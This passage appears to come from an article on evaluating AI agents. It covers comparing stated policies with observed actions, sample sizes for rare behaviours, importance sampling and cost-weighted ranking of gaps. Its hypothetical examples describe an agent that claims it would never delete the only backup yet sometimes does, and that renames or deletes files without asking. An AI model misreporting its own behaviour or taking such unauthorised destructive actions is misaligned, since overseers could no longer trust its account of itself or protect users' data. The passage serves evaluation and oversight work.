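Replays have a related weakness when they all start from one saved point. Forty continuations from that point give a good estimate of what the model does after that one history, but much less information about the entry as a whole, which covers every history that ends with mutual defection. Ten saved points with four continuations each would be more informative about the entry.

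The evaluator also needs to ask the question in several equivalent wordings. If three wordings produce cooperation rates of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.54 in large samples, a gap of 0.12 between the agent's stated policy and its observed choices is no larger than the gap between two of the wordings.

Repeating a prompt helps little if the settings make the output nearly deterministic. Kingston and colleagues ran their experiment at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable word, and again at 0.2. The model's action never changed with the situation in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent at temperature 0, but in only 5 at 0.2. They recommend checking results at a second temperature before treating them as a property of the model, and not scoring agreement between beliefs and actions when the action never varies.

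Testing many situations also creates false alarms. If an agent is perfectly consistent in 20 situations and the evaluator tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one gap will look significant. The evaluator can find out which gaps are real with relatively few extra runs by retesting only the situations that stood out.

### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

An evaluator can ask about a rare situation with a single question, but asking will probably not reveal a rare behaviour. For example, an agent that deletes the only backup 0.8% of the time when it could can still answer "I would never do that" every time it is asked.

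Observed play can reveal it, given enough runs. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.992ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.992 ≈ 373

373 runs without a deletion would be good evidence only that the rate is below 0.8%. An agent with a rate just below that would still delete nearly 80 backups if it met the situation 10,000 times. One deletion in 373 runs would also leave the rate uncertain, because it is compatible with anything from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 67.

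All 373 runs have to reach the situation. If it arises once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, the evaluator would need about 3.7 million tasks to have the same chance of seeing a deletion. This is the strongest argument for replaying from saved points.

For rates much lower than 0.8%, even replays require a great many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number needed with importance sampling, which creates an unsafe version of the model, samples from it, and corrects for the difference between the two versions. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in ten. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful replies. If each of these is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as a thousandth of a reply. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is 1 in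 10,000.

Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a larger reduction for Qwen3 4B, using a method that interpolates between the model and a less safe variant. Such methods need access to the model's probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. They are also likely to work poorly if the less safe variant rarely fails in the way the original does.

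Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst results in a test set. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, these forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. But they can be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of failure that occurs in deployment, and no formula can correct for that omission.

### Which gaps matter most

Some inconsistencies are trivial, so the evaluator can rank them by multiplying three numbers: how often the situation arises, how much more often the agent takes the harmful action than it said it would, and how much harm the action does each time.

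| Action taken without asking | Situations per 10,000 tasks | Stated rate | Rate in play | Cost each time | Cost missing from the stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renames log files | 2,000 | 10% | 50% | $1 | $800 |
| Deletes temporary files in use | 500 | 10% | 25% | $20 | $1,500 |
| Deletes the only backup | 1 | 0% | 4% | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |

Of the three gaps, the one of 4 percentage points matters most and the one of 40 points matters least. Averaging the gaps or counting broken promises would give the opposite impression.

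The backup figure is also the least certain. If the 4% comes from 4 deletions in 100 replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%, which puts the missing cost between about $11,000 and $99,000. Even the low end is far above the other two rows, so the ranking would not change. If the rows were closer, the evaluator should do more runs on the backup, where a small error in the rate changes the total most.

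This calculation measures how misleading the stated policy is, not how dangerous the agent is. An agent that said it would delete the backup 4% of the time, and did so, would have no gap but would still cost $40,000 per 10,000 tasks. The evaluator should therefore also multiply the rate in play by the frequency and the cost, without subtracting the stated rate.

The frequencies of situations should come from ordinary use, because the evaluator decides how many rare situations staged tasks contain. These frequencies can also change with the agent's policy. An agent that asks more questions early in a job will meet fewer emergencies later, so frequencies recorded with an old version may not apply to a new one. A situation that never appeared in 10,000 recorded tasks could still arise as often as three times per 10,000.

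### Choosing a method

Asking for a policy is better when the question is about the policy itself, such as whether an agent's rules contradict each other, whether the agent would treat two customers differently for the same request, or whether it has any rule for a situation its developers consider important. It is also the natural choice when software will carry out the stated policy automatically. In that case, the evaluator should test the program that will run.

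Observed play is better for estimating how often an agent will do something. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objections to questionnaires are strongest here, because a short description leaves out most of what an agent at work would see and do. Observing play in ordinary use is also the only one of these methods that can find situations nobody had imagined.

An evaluator needs both methods to find out whether people can rely on an agent's account of itself, because the answer depends on whether the agent's actions match its statements. For rare situations with high stakes, the evaluator can start by asking the agent about hundreds of cases, which takes little effort, and then stage a smaller number. The staged cases should include some where the agent's answer was reassuring, because a false answer there would otherwise go unnoticed.

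### Starting with a pilot

A pilot that compares both methods can show whether the cheaper one is good enough. In *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, Chen and Schonger recommend such a pilot for experiments on people. The case for one is at least as strong with language models, because the same model can be tested with each method without remembering the other test, and because the evidence on how well models predict their own behavior varies so much between tasks.

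Suppose an evaluator runs a pilot with ten situations and collects 50 answers and 50 actions in each, for 1,000 runs in total. The standard error of the gap between answers and actions in each situation is at most 0.10, so the pilot will reliably detect gaps of about 0.28 or more but miss many smaller ones. This is precise enough to choose a design for the main study. If several gaps are large, the main study should rely on observed actions. If none are, the evaluator can ask about many more situations and check a random sample of the answers against observed actions.

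*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, provides some evidence that a model's behaviour in a few situations can help predict its behaviour in others. The study used 5 to 10 game scenarios to calibrate forecasts for each of seven frontier models. On average, the forecasts explained about half of the variation in behaviour in other scenarios (R² = 0.51). That is useful for planning, but it leaves too much unexplained for a pilot to replace direct tests of the most dangerous situations.

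The choice of pilot situations matters more than their number. Ten common, harmless situations would reveal little about backups, so perhaps half should come from the high-stakes end of the list and the rest from a random draw. If the main study will compare two versions of an agent, the pilot should include both. Chen and Schonger found signs that the effect of a change can reverse direction from one method to the other, so a pilot with only one version could miss the problem that matters most for the comparison.
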